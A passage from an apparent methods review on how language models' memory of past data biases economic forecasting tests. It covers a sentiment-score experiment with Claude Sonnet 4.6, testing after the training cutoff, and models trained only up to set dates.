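Both tests check for memory of the index itself. A model that recognised March 2020 could predict a collapse in confidence from what it knows about the pandemic, without remembering the index, and neither test would detect this. The simulation's lead was widest in those months, when the index fell sharply. The stronger evidence comes from a survey of 1,034 US adults that Lin and colleagues ran between September and November 2026, after the model's training data appear to end.

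#### A "sentiment" score made of returns

Kotawala showed that a model's memory can affect its scores even when it isn't asked to recall a figure. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 no information except the month and asked it to score how positive sentiment about US shares was at the time. The scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the market's actual returns, which an investor might mistake for a useful signal.

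He then asked the same model to recall the return for each month, and removed from the scores whatever the recalled returns could predict:

leftover = score − (a + b × recalled return)

Here a and b are the constants that fit the scores best. The correlation between the leftover and the actual returns was 0.02.

The drop is less informative than it looks. Sonnet's recalled returns were almost the same as the actual ones, so removing one nearly removes the other. Suppose the score had depended only on actual returns, and the recalled returns had a correlation of 0.98 with them. The correlation between score and recalled returns would then be 0.74 × 0.98 ≈ 0.725, and the leftover correlation would be

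(0.74 − 0.725 × 0.98) / √(1 − 0.725²) ≈ 0.04

So the result would have been close to zero whether the model built its score from remembered returns or remembered news about the market. A simpler and better argument is that the model had only a date, so anything in its score that matched the returns must have come from memory.

#### Testing after the cutoff

The cleanest test uses only events that happened after the model's training data ends. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend making this the main test. They warn against the common practice of using a few months of such events to confirm results from earlier years, because small samples can't detect much. Suppose a method is right 60 percent of the time on past data, but only 50 percent of the time when the model can't rely on memory. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 190 new observations, or 16 years of monthly figures.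 Daily data or data on many companies would make the test feasible sooner, though companies that rise and fall together provide less information than the same number of independent companies.

#### Models trained up to a date

The remaining option is to use a model that never learned about the later events. Some researchers train a model on text in date order and save a copy at each date, so the 2010 copy has processed nothing written afterwards. Another way is to train separate models on text up to different dates. With either method, researchers can ask a model whose training text ends in 2010 about 2011 as if it were the future.

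The main drawback is that these copies are less capable. A copy trained on text up to 2010 has much less to learn from than a current model, and a team that needs a copy for every year can rarely afford large ones. The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references gives an idea of the effect of size. A model with 2 billion parameters would score 0.11 on references about renewable energy, against 0.54 for one with 70 billion. When one of these copies forecasts badly, it may be because the future was hard to predict or because the model is weak.

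Later text is also hard to keep out of the training data. A web page first published in 2008 may contain edits from 2015. Chat training can introduce it too, because its examples are usually recent. Changing the years in those examples was enough to make OLMo 2 give the year as 2223, so a model could presumably learn later facts from them as well.

Even a weak dated model can be useful as a control. Arunkumar and colleagues used one to show that scoring above chance on US GDP growth doesn't prove that a model has memorized the figures.
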